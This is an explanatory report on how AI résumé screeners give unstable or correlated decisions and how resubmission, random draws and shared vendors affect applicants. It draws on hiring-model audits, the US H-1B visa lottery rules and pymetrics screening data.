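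Language models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores of candidates for the same job. When both résumés in a pair changed from bullet points to another form, the result changed in 28.5–45.6% of cases, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B was the best at telling stronger candidates from weaker ones, getting 78% of those pairs right, but 29.6% of its comparisons changed. For one of the weaker models, the jumbled layout changed 47% of comparisons, AI polish 40% and extra words 25%.

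These figures don't measure the chance that one applicant overtakes another by rewriting, because both résumés changed form together. Some of the changed decisions also corrected earlier mistakes, or only turned a tie into a preference. The models had only 2 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more consistent.

A good screener should also notice when qualifications change. Castleman, Shen and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) tested this in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They generated résumés for 186 job adverts, then added or removed one to three relevant qualifications. They showed the résumés in pairs to nine models, which could pick one or decline to choose. When the pair differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better résumé in 87–93% of cases, GPT-5 in 83–90% and Llama 3.3 70B in 44–50%. When it differed by three, Claude Sonnet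 4 and GPT-5 were right at least 98% of the time. In most errors, the model declined to choose rather than picking the weaker candidate. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

Castleman and colleagues also gave models pairs of equally qualified résumés, one a rewording of the other, where the right answer was to decline to choose. Most models chose one anyway in more than 10% of these pairs, sometimes citing "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. The paired résumés also differed in hints of race or gender, so the wording may not be the only cause.

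### How the form of the question changes the answer

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, compared six ways of asking a model for a decision, including a yes or no answer, a score out of 100, and a choice between two résumés. They tested four large open-weight models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, with 20 calls per résumé at temperature 0.

Yes-or-no answers were less sensitive than scores to missing qualifications. After the researchers removed three required qualifications, the average score fell in 93–100% of the jobs, depending on the model, but the share of yes answers fell in only 14–86%. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score dropped from 72 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the weakened résumé every time. An applicant facing a yes-or-no screener could therefore make a large improvement and see no effect.

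More differences can be detected with scores than with yes-or-no answers, but each model uses the scale differently. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off that best reproduced each model's yes-or-no answers was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A résumé with a score of 60 would pass with the first two models and fail with the other two.

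Individual scores can also change for irrelevant reasons. GPT-OSS-120B scored one weakened résumé 55 under one surname and 78 under another, putting the two copies on opposite sides of its cut-off. The researchers found no consistent difference between the two groups of Indian surnames they compared, so the gap looks more like noise than a preference for one group.

When models compare résumés directly, the order also affects their choice. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and Nemotron-3-Ultra did so 58% more often. In lists of four, the strongest résumé was most likely to be picked when it came last. If a deployer ranks applicants this way, an unchanged résumé can get a different result because its position changed.

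### Sending the identical file again

In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) tested two decision models, Jev and Laya, and two general-purpose language models from OpenAI. They scored 572 unchanged CVs seven times each to find out how much of the variation in scores is run-to-run noise. They then added one line to each CV, giving a name or stating a gender, ethnicity or region of origin.

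| Model | Fit/not-fit labels that differed from the CV's usual label | Top-five places that changed between runs | Top-five CVs displaced by one added line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.6% | 29.6% | 24.5–50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 18.3% | 3.7–14.8% |
| Jev | 0.7% | 2.9% | 0–8.2% |
| Laya | 0% | 0% | 11.8–23.5% |

The labels were fairly stable, but the shortlists varied more, partly because the OpenAI models often gave tied scores around fifth place. An applicant just below the cutoff therefore has more reason to resubmit than the label figures suggest. Laya always gave the same answer to the same file, but adding one line displaced up to a quarter of its shortlist. Although its answers on identical files were repeatable, it was barely better than chance at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones.

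In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 screened records of 1,131 research papers twice under the same conditions. It kept 493 in the first run and 509 in the second, but the two runs disagreed on 94. If the records were job applicants and those rejected in the first run applied again, the second run would admit 55 more. Only 15 of those 55 met the review's criteria, compared with 261 of the 493 kept in the first run.

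### Why a second answer can differ

Suppose a system refuses an applicant in March and accepts her in April. She may have received a new draw, the scoring may be unstable, or she may be better qualified. A log of p and u lets the deployer tell these apart. If u is the same in both months, the draw didn't cause the change, and they can look into why p rose.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) separates two kinds of reliability that help here. Test-retest reliability is consistency when the same prompt runs again, and parallel-forms reliability is consistency across prompts that mean the same thing in different words. The deployer can check both by scoring two more files in April:

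| File | p |
|---|---|
| March file, scored in March | 0.30 |
| March file, scored again in April | 0.32 |
| March facts in April's wording | 0.41 |
| April file, with a new qualification | 0.45 |

Rerunning the model accounts for 0.02 of the total rise of 0.15, the wording for 0.09 and the qualification for 0.04. If her u is 0.38, she was accepted because of the wording, since the qualification alone would have raised her p only to about 0.36. Each p should be an average of several runs, because a difference of 0.04 could otherwise be noise. This check is impossible when a model samples "accept" or "refuse" directly, because the scoring and the draw then happen in one step, with no separate p and u.

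### Four versions of one résumé

Suppose an applicant has four versions of her résumé with the same facts, and the model gives them acceptance probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. She doesn't know which is best, so she sends them in random order until one succeeds. The table shows her chance of at least one acceptance.

| Versions sent | Fresh draw each time | Fixed draw | Fixed draw, p averaged over all four versions |
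|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 58% | 43% | 35% |
| 3 | 73% | 48% | 35% |
| 4 | 83% | 50% | 35% |

When each submission gets a fresh draw, nearly all the gain comes from the draws. Submitting a single version with p = 0.35 four times would already produce at least one acceptance 82% of the time. With a fixed draw, the whole gain from 35% to 50% comes from unstable scoring. If half of 1,000 such applicants send one version and half send all four, a fixed draw accepts about 175 of the first group and 250 of the second.

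Rewording can also raise an applicant's chances more than a real improvement does. A course that raised p by 0.1 for every version would increase a single submission's chance of success from 35% to 45%, while four rewordings without the course give a 50% chance.

Applicants don't all have the same tools for rewriting résumés. Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two Tickets are Better than One*, had several language models improve technology résumés without adding facts, then scored the results with open-source screening software. For a product manager job, the more expensive models raised unqualified applicants' résumés to about the same scores as qualified applicants' original résumés. Cheaper models helped much less. Some résumés scored worse after rewriting, and a second pass with the same model changed little, so an applicant with one tool may quickly run out of useful versions.

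### Announcing a random rule

A deployer might hope that randomness discourages this kind of effort. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, study applicants who know the published rule and change a feature, without becoming better qualified, whenever the gain in their chance of acceptance outweighs the effort.

In one example, half of the applicants are qualified and have a certain feature, such as a certificate, and the other half are unqualified and lack it. An unqualified applicant can buy a certificate for 0.5, and being accepted is worth 1. If the deployer accepts only applicants with certificates, all the unqualified applicants buy one, so everyone is accepted and half of the decisions are wrong. Accepting everyone or no one regardless of certificates also gets half of the decisions wrong.

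Suppose the deployer announces that it will accept everyone with a certificate and half of those without one. Buying a certificate raises an applicant's chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%. That increase is worth exactly the certificate's price, so nobody gains by buying one. The deployer is right about all the qualified applicants and half of the unqualified ones, so its accuracy is 75%.

A fixed rule can also be accurate but wasteful. In another example, features run from 1 to 100, people at 50 or above are qualified, and gaining each point takes effort worth a third of a place. A cut-off of 52 is perfectly accurate, because someone at 49 would need effort worth a full place to reach it. But qualified people at 50 and 51 also have to gain points to be accepted. Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus the effort that qualified people put into changing their features. They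 prove that, with one feature and some mild conditions on the effort needed to change it, at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to change anything. Under such a rule, p never rises between two feature values by more than the effort needed to move from one to the other.

When rewording takes almost no effort, this condition requires p to be almost the same for every wording of the same facts. The audits suggest that current screeners are far from meeting it. Geary and Gouk found a related limit in their experiments. A random choice between two decision trees was up to 8–15 percentage points more accurate than the best single tree, depending on the dataset, but only when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard. Once everyone could game the system, neither the random choice nor the single tree did better than chance.

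### When applicants can come back

The 75% accuracy in the certificate example also depends on each applicant getting only one draw. With fresh draws and free retries, an unqualified applicant without a certificate has a 75% chance of getting in within two tries and a 97% chance within five. Accuracy falls to 62.5% with two tries and about 52% with five. People still don't buy certificates, but only because trying again is cheaper.

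Braverman and Garg mention students who take the SAT, a US university admissions test, several times. They treat retaking the test as a way to raise the score at a cost, and in their model the university still makes one decision, based on the final score.

A fixed draw doesn't rescue the announced rule if applicants can edit their files after a refusal. Someone refused at p = 0.5 knows that her u is at least 0.5. A certificate now takes her from certain refusal to certain acceptance, so it is worth 1 and costs 0.5. Everyone who was refused buys one, and accuracy drops back to 50%. In general, if an applicant is refused at p and can raise it to p′, her chance of success on the second try is

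(p′ − p) / (1 − p)

This is larger than p′ − p, the gain she would have expected from the edit before applying. A refusal therefore makes editing more attractive, even when the draw never changes.

In this example, the deployer can restore the 75% by refusing everyone without a certificate and randomly accepting half of those with one. An applicant refused at p = 0 learns nothing about u, so buying a certificate still costs 0.5 and gives a 50% chance of acceptance. The draw must be fixed, because fresh draws would eventually let in everyone with a certificate and make buying one worthwhile. The drawback is that half of the qualified applicants are refused for the whole round.

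Applicants also have to believe that the deployer will keep its promise. If nobody buys a certificate, the certificates show exactly who is qualified, and the deployer could reach 100% accuracy by abandoning the lottery. Braverman and Garg prove that the deployer has an incentive to abandon any random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed one. A sealed key commits the deployer to u but not to p, so it would also have to publish the rule for p. Braverman and Garg add that commitment is harder with several deployers, because an applicant's overall chance depends on the number of deployers and each deployer gains little by keeping a lottery for the benefit of all. Some places may also require identical applicants to get identical answers.

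### What the defences cost honest applicants

The simplest defence is to limit attempts. In the four-version example, a limit of two leaves a 58% chance with fresh draws and 43% with a fixed draw. The limit doesn't stop applicants from testing versions at home, which is easy if the screening software is open source or the employer uses a public model. It also hurts applicants who sent the wrong file or who finished a course after using up their attempts.

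If each resubmission gets a fresh random draw, a waiting period only slows retries down, as monthly pools do. It is more useful when the draw is fixed, mainly because it stops applicants from quickly sending many versions to learn which changes get a résumé accepted. Waiting periods burden applicants who need the job now and anyone who gains a qualification the week after a refusal.

Fees can deter applicants who have improved without deterring those who have only reworded their résumés. By the formula above, an applicant refused at p = 0.35 under a fixed draw has a 23% chance if she sends a reworded version with p = 0.5, but only a 15% chance if she makes a real improvement that raises p to 0.45. A fee equal to a fifth of the value of a place would therefore deter her from resubmitting after the improvement but not after the rewording. Some applicants may also be unable to afford the fee.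 The deployer could refund it when it confirms that an application contains something new.

If the deployer keeps the first result for the whole round, a refused applicant can't improve her chances by resubmitting, whether she keeps the wording or changes it. But the same person in the example then has a 20% or a 50% chance depending on which version she happened to send first. This favours people who can afford a better rewriting tool or who know to test versions beforehand. It also ignores any real improvement until the next round.

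Averaging over rewordings deals with the cause instead. The deployer has a model rewrite each résumé several ways, scores every version and uses the mean as p, which in the example is 0.35 whichever version the applicant submits. Scoring the same version repeatedly is not enough. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare pairs of chatbot answers 50 times. A majority vote needed 11 calls on average to match the 50-call result 95% of the time, but rewording the instructions still changed the majority in a quarter of the cases tested. In essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that repeated calls make a model's score more precise but don't remove its tendency to be too harsh or too lenient.

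Averaging over rewrites requires the deployer to make several model calls per applicant. For applicants, the main risk is that a rewrite drops or invents a fact, so they should be able to see the rewritten versions. People who write well also lose an advantage, which is unfair if the job involves writing. Averaging protects against applicants rewording their résumés only if the deployer's versions are as varied as those an applicant could produce.

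Cohen and colleagues propose a similar scheme, in which the employer rewrites each résumé once and considers the rewritten version together with the original. This gives applicants without a good rewriting tool the benefit of one. They also prove that as the employer increases the number of rewrites, the outcome stops depending on which tools an applicant could use. The proof assumes that rewriting completely replaces an applicant's style and leaves the facts unchanged.

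The deployer can also require new evidence before reopening a case. A returning applicant says what has changed and attaches proof, since a chatbot can easily invent a course. If nothing relevant is new, the software returns the stored decision. Otherwise, the deployer scores the new file and compares its p with the same u. Combined with averaging, this lets the course in the example raise the applicant's p from 0.35 to 0.45, while rewording does not change it.

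A model could help identify what is new in a resubmitted résumé by marking each qualification as present, absent or unclear. When Roy and colleagues tested this format, all four models reliably detected added qualifications, but they detected only 26–87% of removed ones. If a model wrongly marked a missing qualification as present in the first résumé, it would detect no change when the applicant later earned it, so she needs a way to have a person check the result.

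Of these defences, reopening on new evidence does the least harm to people who have really improved, but it requires the most paperwork from them. Experience from informal work is harder to prove than a certified qualification. Applicants who left out a qualification the first time should also be able to add it, because the evidence is new to the deployer even if the qualification is old. None of this stops someone who resubmits under a second identity.

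## Duplicate entries in a real lottery: the US H-1B visa

The US government's lottery for H-1B work visas provides counts of how many people had extra entries, before and after the rules limited each person to one draw. A computer picks entries at random, and officials later check whether the winners qualify. No AI model makes these decisions, but the evidence is relevant to decisions by models because a second entry works like a resubmission with a fresh draw.

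### The draw by registration

The H-1B visa lets US employers hire foreign workers temporarily for jobs that require a degree in a specific field. Congress limits new visas to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with a US master's or higher degree. Since 2020, employers have had to register each worker online with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), an agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). If demand exceeds the limit, USCIS holds a draw in the spring for the fiscal year that starts in October. Employers may then file a petition, the full application, only for the workers drawn.

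Before 2024, each registration was a separate entry, and any number of employers could register the same worker. In the draw for fiscal 2024, about 25% of registrations won. Because the pool was so large, the entries were nearly independent, and the resubmission formula gives a worker's chance of at least one win.

| Registrations for one person | Chance of at least one win |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
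| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 10 | 94% |

The fiscal 2023 pool included more than 80 registrations for one person, according to DHS's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024), the rule that later changed the draw.

Extra entries also lower everyone else's chances, because the number of visas is fixed. Suppose 780 of 1,000 people have one registration and 220 have four, which is close to the real mix for fiscal 2024. If 25% of the 1,660 registrations win, the 415 wins go to about 195 people with one registration and 150 people with four. The other 70 go to people who have already won. If USCIS drew 345 people instead of 415 registrations, everyone would have about a 35% chance.

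At the time, a registration cost $10, so three more cost $30 and added 43 percentage points to the chance of selection. However, each extra registration required a different employer to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it was offering a real job. Resubmitting a file to an automated screener is easier, although a visa may also be worth more effort than most things people apply for.

### One entry per person

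With the March 2024 draw, USCIS began entering each person only once, no matter how many employers had registered them. If a person is selected, every employer that registered them may file a petition, so having several job offers still gives a worker a choice of employer but doesn't improve the odds of selection.

| Fiscal year | Draw | Registrations for people with more than one | Average per person |
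|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | By registration | 408,891 | 1.70 |
| 2025 | By person | 47,314 | 1.06 |
| 2026 | By person | 7,828 | 1.01 |

In fiscal 2024, nearly 100,000 people had more than one registration, with about four each. The next year, only about 20,000 people did, with two or three each.

A draw by person, like a keyed hash of identity, needs an identifier that is hard to duplicate. DHS chose the number of a valid passport. After objections on behalf of refugees and stateless people, who may be unable to get a passport, it also allowed a travel document valid for entering the United States. Employers may register a worker under only one document, which must be the one the worker intends to travel on.

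DHS rejected several other identifiers. Many applicants have no Social Security number because they have never worked in the United States. Collecting fingerprints or photographs before the draw would have been impractical, especially for people abroad. Work permit numbers were unsuitable because one person could have several permits, or both a permit and a passport.

Passport numbers alone can't reveal every duplicate, since people with two nationalities may have two passports. USCIS also collects each worker's legal name, date of birth and country of birth, and uses them to look for people registered under more than one document. If it finds someone registered under two passports, it may declare the registrations invalid and deny or revoke any petition based on them, even if both passports are genuine. It can make exceptions for changes between registration and petition, such as a new surname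 after marriage or a replacement for a stolen passport, and it normally lets the employer explain a mismatch before acting on it.

If each entry has a 25% chance of winning, entering again under a second passport raises a person's chance of a win to 44% if nobody notices. But if USCIS catches more than about 43% of the winners who do this and cancels their wins, using two passports gives a lower chance of a visa than using one. This calculation leaves out any further penalty for fraud.

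An invented passport number is even less useful, because the employer must later submit evidence of the document used at registration. Some commenters on a later rule said that staffing companies were altering passport numbers to enter workers several times, and one asked for a scanned passport with every registration. DHS declined, relying on the check at the petition stage. USCIS saves work by examining documents only for the winners, but a false entry can take a place in the draw before anyone discovers it.

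### Other explanations for the fall

Weaker demand can't explain the first drop. Registrations for people with more than one fell by 88% from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2025, but USCIS's count of people in the pool fell by only 1%, from about 446,000 to 442,000. The following year, the number of people fell by about 23%, to roughly 340,000. That may account for part of the second drop, but registrations for people with more than one fell much faster, by 83%.

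The law firm Adams and Reese attributes the drops to both the passport-based draw and a rise in the registration fee from $10 to $215. The fee rose only after the March 2024 draw, so it could have contributed to the second drop but not to the first, which was much larger. Under the old draw, three extra registrations at $215 each would have cost $645 and added the same 43 percentage points to the chance of selection, which many employers or workers would probably have thought worthwhile. Under the passport-based draw, duplicates don't improve the chance of selection, even at $10 each.

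Fraud investigations are harder to rule out. USCIS announced in 2023 that it had extensively investigated the previous two draws and was preparing to refer cases for prosecution. Employers planning for March 2024 therefore faced both a greater risk of punishment and a new draw, and no comparison group faced only one of them. The sworn statement about a real job offer had not prevented the earlier duplicates, so the threat of punishment would have had to become much more credible within a year to cause the whole fall. The change in the draw is more likely to be the main cause, because it removed the benefit of a duplicate even for people who didn't expect to be caught.

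### More entries for higher wages

In March 2026, USCIS began giving some people more entries than others, though each person could still win only once. DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) bases the number of entries on the wage the employer offers. The Department of Labor publishes four wage levels for each occupation in each area, with level III at the median. A person gets one entry for an offer at level I and four for an offer at level IV.

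DHS estimated the odds for a pool of 320,711 people and 94,900 winners, with 28% of people at level I, 55% at level II, 12% at level III and 5% at level IV. Its estimates rise in exact proportion to the number of entries, which it acknowledges is a simplification. Four entries give less than four times the chance of one, because each person can win only once. The "one win each" column below therefore uses the resubmission formula, with the chance per entry set to about 17% so that 94,900 people win. The next column repeats the calculation with the same assumptions for the 211,600 registrations that employers submitted for fiscal 2027. *H-1B Cap Reached*, by the law firm Wolfsdorf Rosenthal, reports that figure. The last column shows the results for clients of another firm, Manifest Law.

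| Wage level | Entries | DHS estimate | One win each | With 211,600 people | Manifest Law clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 15% | 17% | 28% | 24.5% |
| II | 2 | 31% | 31% | 47% | 50.0% |
| III | 3 | 46% | 43% | 62% | 69.2% |
| IV | 4 | 61% | 52% | 72% | 65.2% |

Manifest Law's clients did better than DHS had projected at every level, and the smaller pool is enough to explain most of the difference. Their lower rate at level IV than at level III goes against the weights and may be chance. (The calculations, like DHS's own, ignore the separate draw for people with advanced US degrees.)

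Duplicate registrations can now reduce a worker's chance of selection. If employers register the same person at different wage levels, USCIS uses the lowest, so someone with offers at levels I and IV gets one entry. Commenters objected that this penalises an employer making a genuine level IV offer. DHS replied that counting the highest offer would encourage frivolous registrations at inflated wages, and that it expects employers to ask workers about their other offers.

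The incentive is now to state a higher wage level rather than to submit duplicate registrations. Going from level I to level IV raises the chance of selection from 28% to 72%, about as much as going from one registration to four did under the old draw. For a model's decisions, a duplicate gives an applicant another draw u, whereas a higher stated wage level raises the probability p.

An earlier DHS rule, from 2021, would have made this incentive stronger because it would have filled the places from level IV downwards. In the pool DHS assumed, everyone at levels III and IV would have won, along with 23% of people at level II and nobody at level I. Claiming level III instead of level I would have raised a person's chance from 0% to 100%, compared with 17% to 43% in the weighted draw. DHS preferred the weighted draw because it leaves employers a chance at every wage level.

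### Stating a higher level without paying more

Employers can reach a higher level honestly by offering more money. The National Law Review reports that the new draw has prompted some employers with critical needs to raise wages. But the level also depends on the occupation and the location, and people who commented on the rule described several ways to exploit this:

- An employer could classify a job under an occupation with lower typical wages, so that the same salary reaches a higher level.
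- It could name a workplace in a cheaper area and move the worker after the visa is approved.
- It could offer a high hourly wage for a part-time job.
- It could pay the stated salary and secretly take some of it back from the worker.

Some of these are allowed in certain forms. For example, DHS accepts that an employer may move a job to a cheaper area and keep the same salary, as long as the job is real and the worker will work there. Moving the worker back later would bring close scrutiny.

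USCIS's rules for assigning the wage level include some safeguards. If a job has several locations, the one with the lowest wage level counts, and if the employer states a salary range, the bottom of the range counts. Without the location rule, an employer could send someone for a few days a year to a place where their salary reaches a higher level, and claim the extra entries.

Other checks come after the draw. The petition must give the same identity and occupation as the registration, include evidence for the wage level, and offer a wage that meets that level. The law firm Duane Morris warns employers in *FY 2027 H-1B Lottery* (2026) to keep the petition and registration consistent. USCIS may also reject a later petition that lowers the wage if it concludes the employer was trying to improve its odds unfairly. Its officers also visit workplaces unannounced and can check what a worker earns.

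Officials can compare forms to catch an employer who claims wage level IV in the lottery registration and level II in the petition. If the employer gives the same wrong occupation on both, an official has to judge whether the job fits that occupation, and some jobs plausibly fit two or three. Similarly, a deployer who stores first applications can detect when a later one differs, but not when both contain the same false information.

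### The first weighted draw

Registrations fell by 38.5%, from 343,981 to 211,600, according to Wolfsdorf Rosenthal. Duplicates can explain at most 6% of this fall, because so few remained. Worse odds at level I and a separate $100,000 fee on some H-1B petitions may each have discouraged some employers. President Trump imposed the fee in September 2025, and it was still in force when employers registered in March 2026. The totals alone don't show how much each factor contributed.

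A federal judge voided the fee in June 2026 (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*), and an appeals court refused to revive it in July (Chowdhury, 2026, *Trump administration loses appeal over $100,000 H-1B visa fee*). These rulings do not concern the weighted draw. Before the draw, the law firm Cozen O'Connor reported in *FY2027 H-1B Lottery Registration Period Announced* that an association of immigration lawyers thought a lawsuit against the weighting was possible.

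It is also unclear how much employers changed the wage levels they stated. Lawfully's *H-1B Lottery Analysis*, which is a company estimate and not an official count, describes a shift of 11 to 12% towards each of the two highest levels. These figures are probably changes in each level's share of the pool, because total registrations fell too much for them to be changes in the number of registrations. If the wage mix that DHS assumed shifted that much, level I would have only about 10% of the winners. Wolfsdorf Rosenthal puts the actual figure at 17.7%, close to the 17% that the calculation for 211,600 people gives with no shift.

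The early figures therefore show little sign of a mass move to higher levels, though USCIS had not released detailed selection rates when it announced on July 17 that it had enough petitions. Even those rates would not show whether a level IV registration came from a better-paid job or from a more favourable description of the same job. To find that out, USCIS would have to compare the registrations with the wages employers later pay and the work people do.

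## Applying to many employers that use one vendor: the pymetrics data

Before 2024, each employer that registered a worker for the H-1B visa lottery gave that worker another chance. Applying to several employers should also give a job seeker several chances, but this is less certain when one vendor screens for all of them. Bommasani and colleagues studied such a case using records from the hiring vendor pymetrics. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

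### One set of games for every employer

Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each role, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the employer's current staff from that of random people in the pymetrics database. At the standard cut-off score of 0.5, the models on average do not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these as refusals, because a position attracts about 2,400 applications and recruiters are unlikely to look at those the model does not recommend.

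Twelve of the games are the same for every position. pymetrics stores an applicant's results and reuses them if the applicant applies for another of its positions within 330 days. Applicants cannot retake the games during that time.

The rule stops a refused applicant from resubmitting by playing again the next day in the hope of a better score. But it also sends one bad result to every employer. Suppose five employers use the same model, and an applicant would pass it on seven days out of ten. With stored results, she has a 30% chance of being refused by all five. If she played separately for each employer, the chance would be 0.2% (0.3⁵). Five attempts at a single job would give her a 99.8% chance of passing at least once, which is why an employer would want to forbid retakes.

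A vendor could keep the ban on replaying for the same employer but let applicants play again for a different one. The drawbacks are that applicants would have to play up to 16 games for each employer, and those who apply widely might improve with practice.

### Refusals from every position

Some employers share a model as well as the test results. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that more than one company used, linking 142 pairs of employers. A person who applies to both employers in a pair gets the same score twice. Few people did this, so most of the evidence concerns people whom different pymetrics models scored on the same games.

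Of the 35,712 people who applied for four positions, the models rejected 10% for all four. Of the 522 who applied for ten, the models rejected 4% (about 20 people) for all ten. If each position had a 41.8% rejection rate and the decisions were independent, these figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. These estimates are rough because rejection rates differ between positions, but the observed figures also exceeded the study's own baseline for every number of applications.

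For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The companies chose whom to call back in their own ways, some with algorithms and some without. The results were close to what we would expect if the companies had decided independently. Among invented applicants with four applications, for example, 29% got no callback, compared with the expected 33%.

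The contrast suggests that a shared vendor makes refusals cluster on the same people, but the two groups of applicants also differed. The experimenters designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, while real applicants vary. Suppose each position refuses half of the applicants 20% of the time and the other half 64% of the time, for an average of 42%. Even if decisions are independent within each half, about 8% of people will get four refusals out of four. Such variation could therefore explain much of the 10% figure, but less of the 4% figure, since only 0.6% would get ten refusals out of ten.

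Real applicants also decide when to stop applying, whereas in the experiment the researchers chose how many applications to send. Someone who finds a job has less reason to apply again, so the people who applied for ten positions probably include more of those whom the models kept rejecting.

Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of how good the applicants were, so they can't determine how many of the repeated refusals were mistakes. They also lacked data from other vendors, whose résumé or video screening may behave differently, and did not know how recruiters used the recommendations. The study counted positions, and the average employer had 11, so several of a person's refusals may have come from one company. The study also found racial disparities at some positions.

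### How many applications it takes

A simulation avoids the problem of applicants choosing when to stop applying. Bommasani and colleagues picked 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics score their stored games with 495 models, which worked for 939 applicants. Each of these applicants got recommendations from at least 52 models, or 11%.

Nobody applies for 495 jobs, so the researchers also built a more realistic set for each person, made up of the models that person had actually faced and any model that shared an applicant with one of those. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's set until fewer than one person in 1,000 failed them all. This took 25 models, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

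In the real data, 84% of people applied only once. The true number of applications needed could be higher than 25, because two positions may use the same model, and a recommendation only passes an application on to a recruiter.

### Why employers might share an algorithm that makes them worse off

This situation is called algorithmic monoculture, after farms that all plant the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can hurt employers even when the shared algorithm is better than what each had before. In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates either with its own reviewers or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

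If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If the firms rank separately, they sometimes disagree about who is best, and then the second firm can still hire its own first choice. That person is better on average than the second choice on either list.

For example, suppose three candidates are worth 20, 10 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own reviewers rank the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.8% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires under the Mallows model, one of the ranking models in the paper, in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

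| This firm uses | Other firm uses reviewers | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reviewers | 12.41 | 12.29 |
| The algorithm | 12.77 | 12.36 |

Each firm does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. They then get 12.36 each, compared with 12.41 if both had kept their reviewers. The loss is small, and in this example both firms gain from sharing once the algorithm puts the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time.

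Separate evaluations have a larger advantage over a shared algorithm when there are many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models each firm as having a noisy estimate of each applicant's value. If the firms' errors are independent and very large errors are rare enough, nearly all the jobs go to the best applicants as the number of firms grows. An applicant needs only one estimate above the hiring cutoff, and with enough estimates, a stronger applicant's highest one is almost always above a weaker applicant's. Firms that share an algorithm all make the same mistakes, so adding more of them doesn't correct those mistakes.

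Language models only partly fit this theory, because a more accurate model can be worth more than a varied set. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated hiring with real résumés and compared the results with human ratings. Among the markets that used language models, employers did worst when they all shared one model. They did best when they chose among the latest models from five companies, which worked better than choosing at random from a larger, more varied set of 20. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* argues that a vendor could do at least as well by combining many algorithms into one score as by leaving them separate, though this may not be practical.

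### Shared parts and similar models

Employers can also get similar decisions from different models built from the same parts. The pymetrics models serve different employers but share most of their games and a database of comparison players. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested how much such sharing concentrates failures on the same people. Its measure is the share of people whom every model fails, divided by the share expected if the failures were independent. A value of 1 means the failures don't cluster on the same people.

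Researchers trained models for related tasks, such as predicting a person's income and health insurance from census data. They used either the same sample of people for every model or separate samples of the same population. Models trained on the same sample generally failed the same people more often, but their individual error rates were almost identical to those of models trained on separate samples, so an employer that checks only its own model's accuracy would miss the difference.

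Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. For pictures of faces, failures clustered less among models that started from a shared foundation model than among models trained from scratch. Failures clustered more when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top than when they retrained the whole model.

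More recently, Kim and colleagues studied 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues then simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms and a randomly chosen model at each, about 20% of applicants still got no interview. That share would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the firms had decided independently and 75% if they had all used the same model. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job.

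Part of this agreement comes from the training that follows pretraining. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had the base and fully trained versions of ten open-weight models choose which of two invented job seekers to call back. They counted a person as excluded if at least nine of the ten models called them back less than half the time. The excluded share rose from 5.6% with the base versions to 17.3% with the fully trained ones, compared with about 1% if each model's result were an independent coin flip.

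Much of the increase seems to come from better judgment, since the trained models' choices depended more on skills and experience. But eight of the ten trained models also called back older applicants less often than their base versions did. Exclusion averaged 20.1% for the older group and 14.5% for the younger one. A deployer that switches to another company's model for variety may therefore get many of the same refusals, including some based on applicants' age.

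### One draw or five

Random draws can make employers' decisions differ when a shared model would otherwise make them identical. Suppose a person applies to five employers and has a probability p = 0.5 of being accepted by each. If each employer makes its own draw, the chance of five refusals is 0.5⁵, or 3%. If all five use one draw u, the chance is 50%. The average number of acceptances is 2.5 in both cases, but with a shared draw, half of applicants get five and the other half get none.

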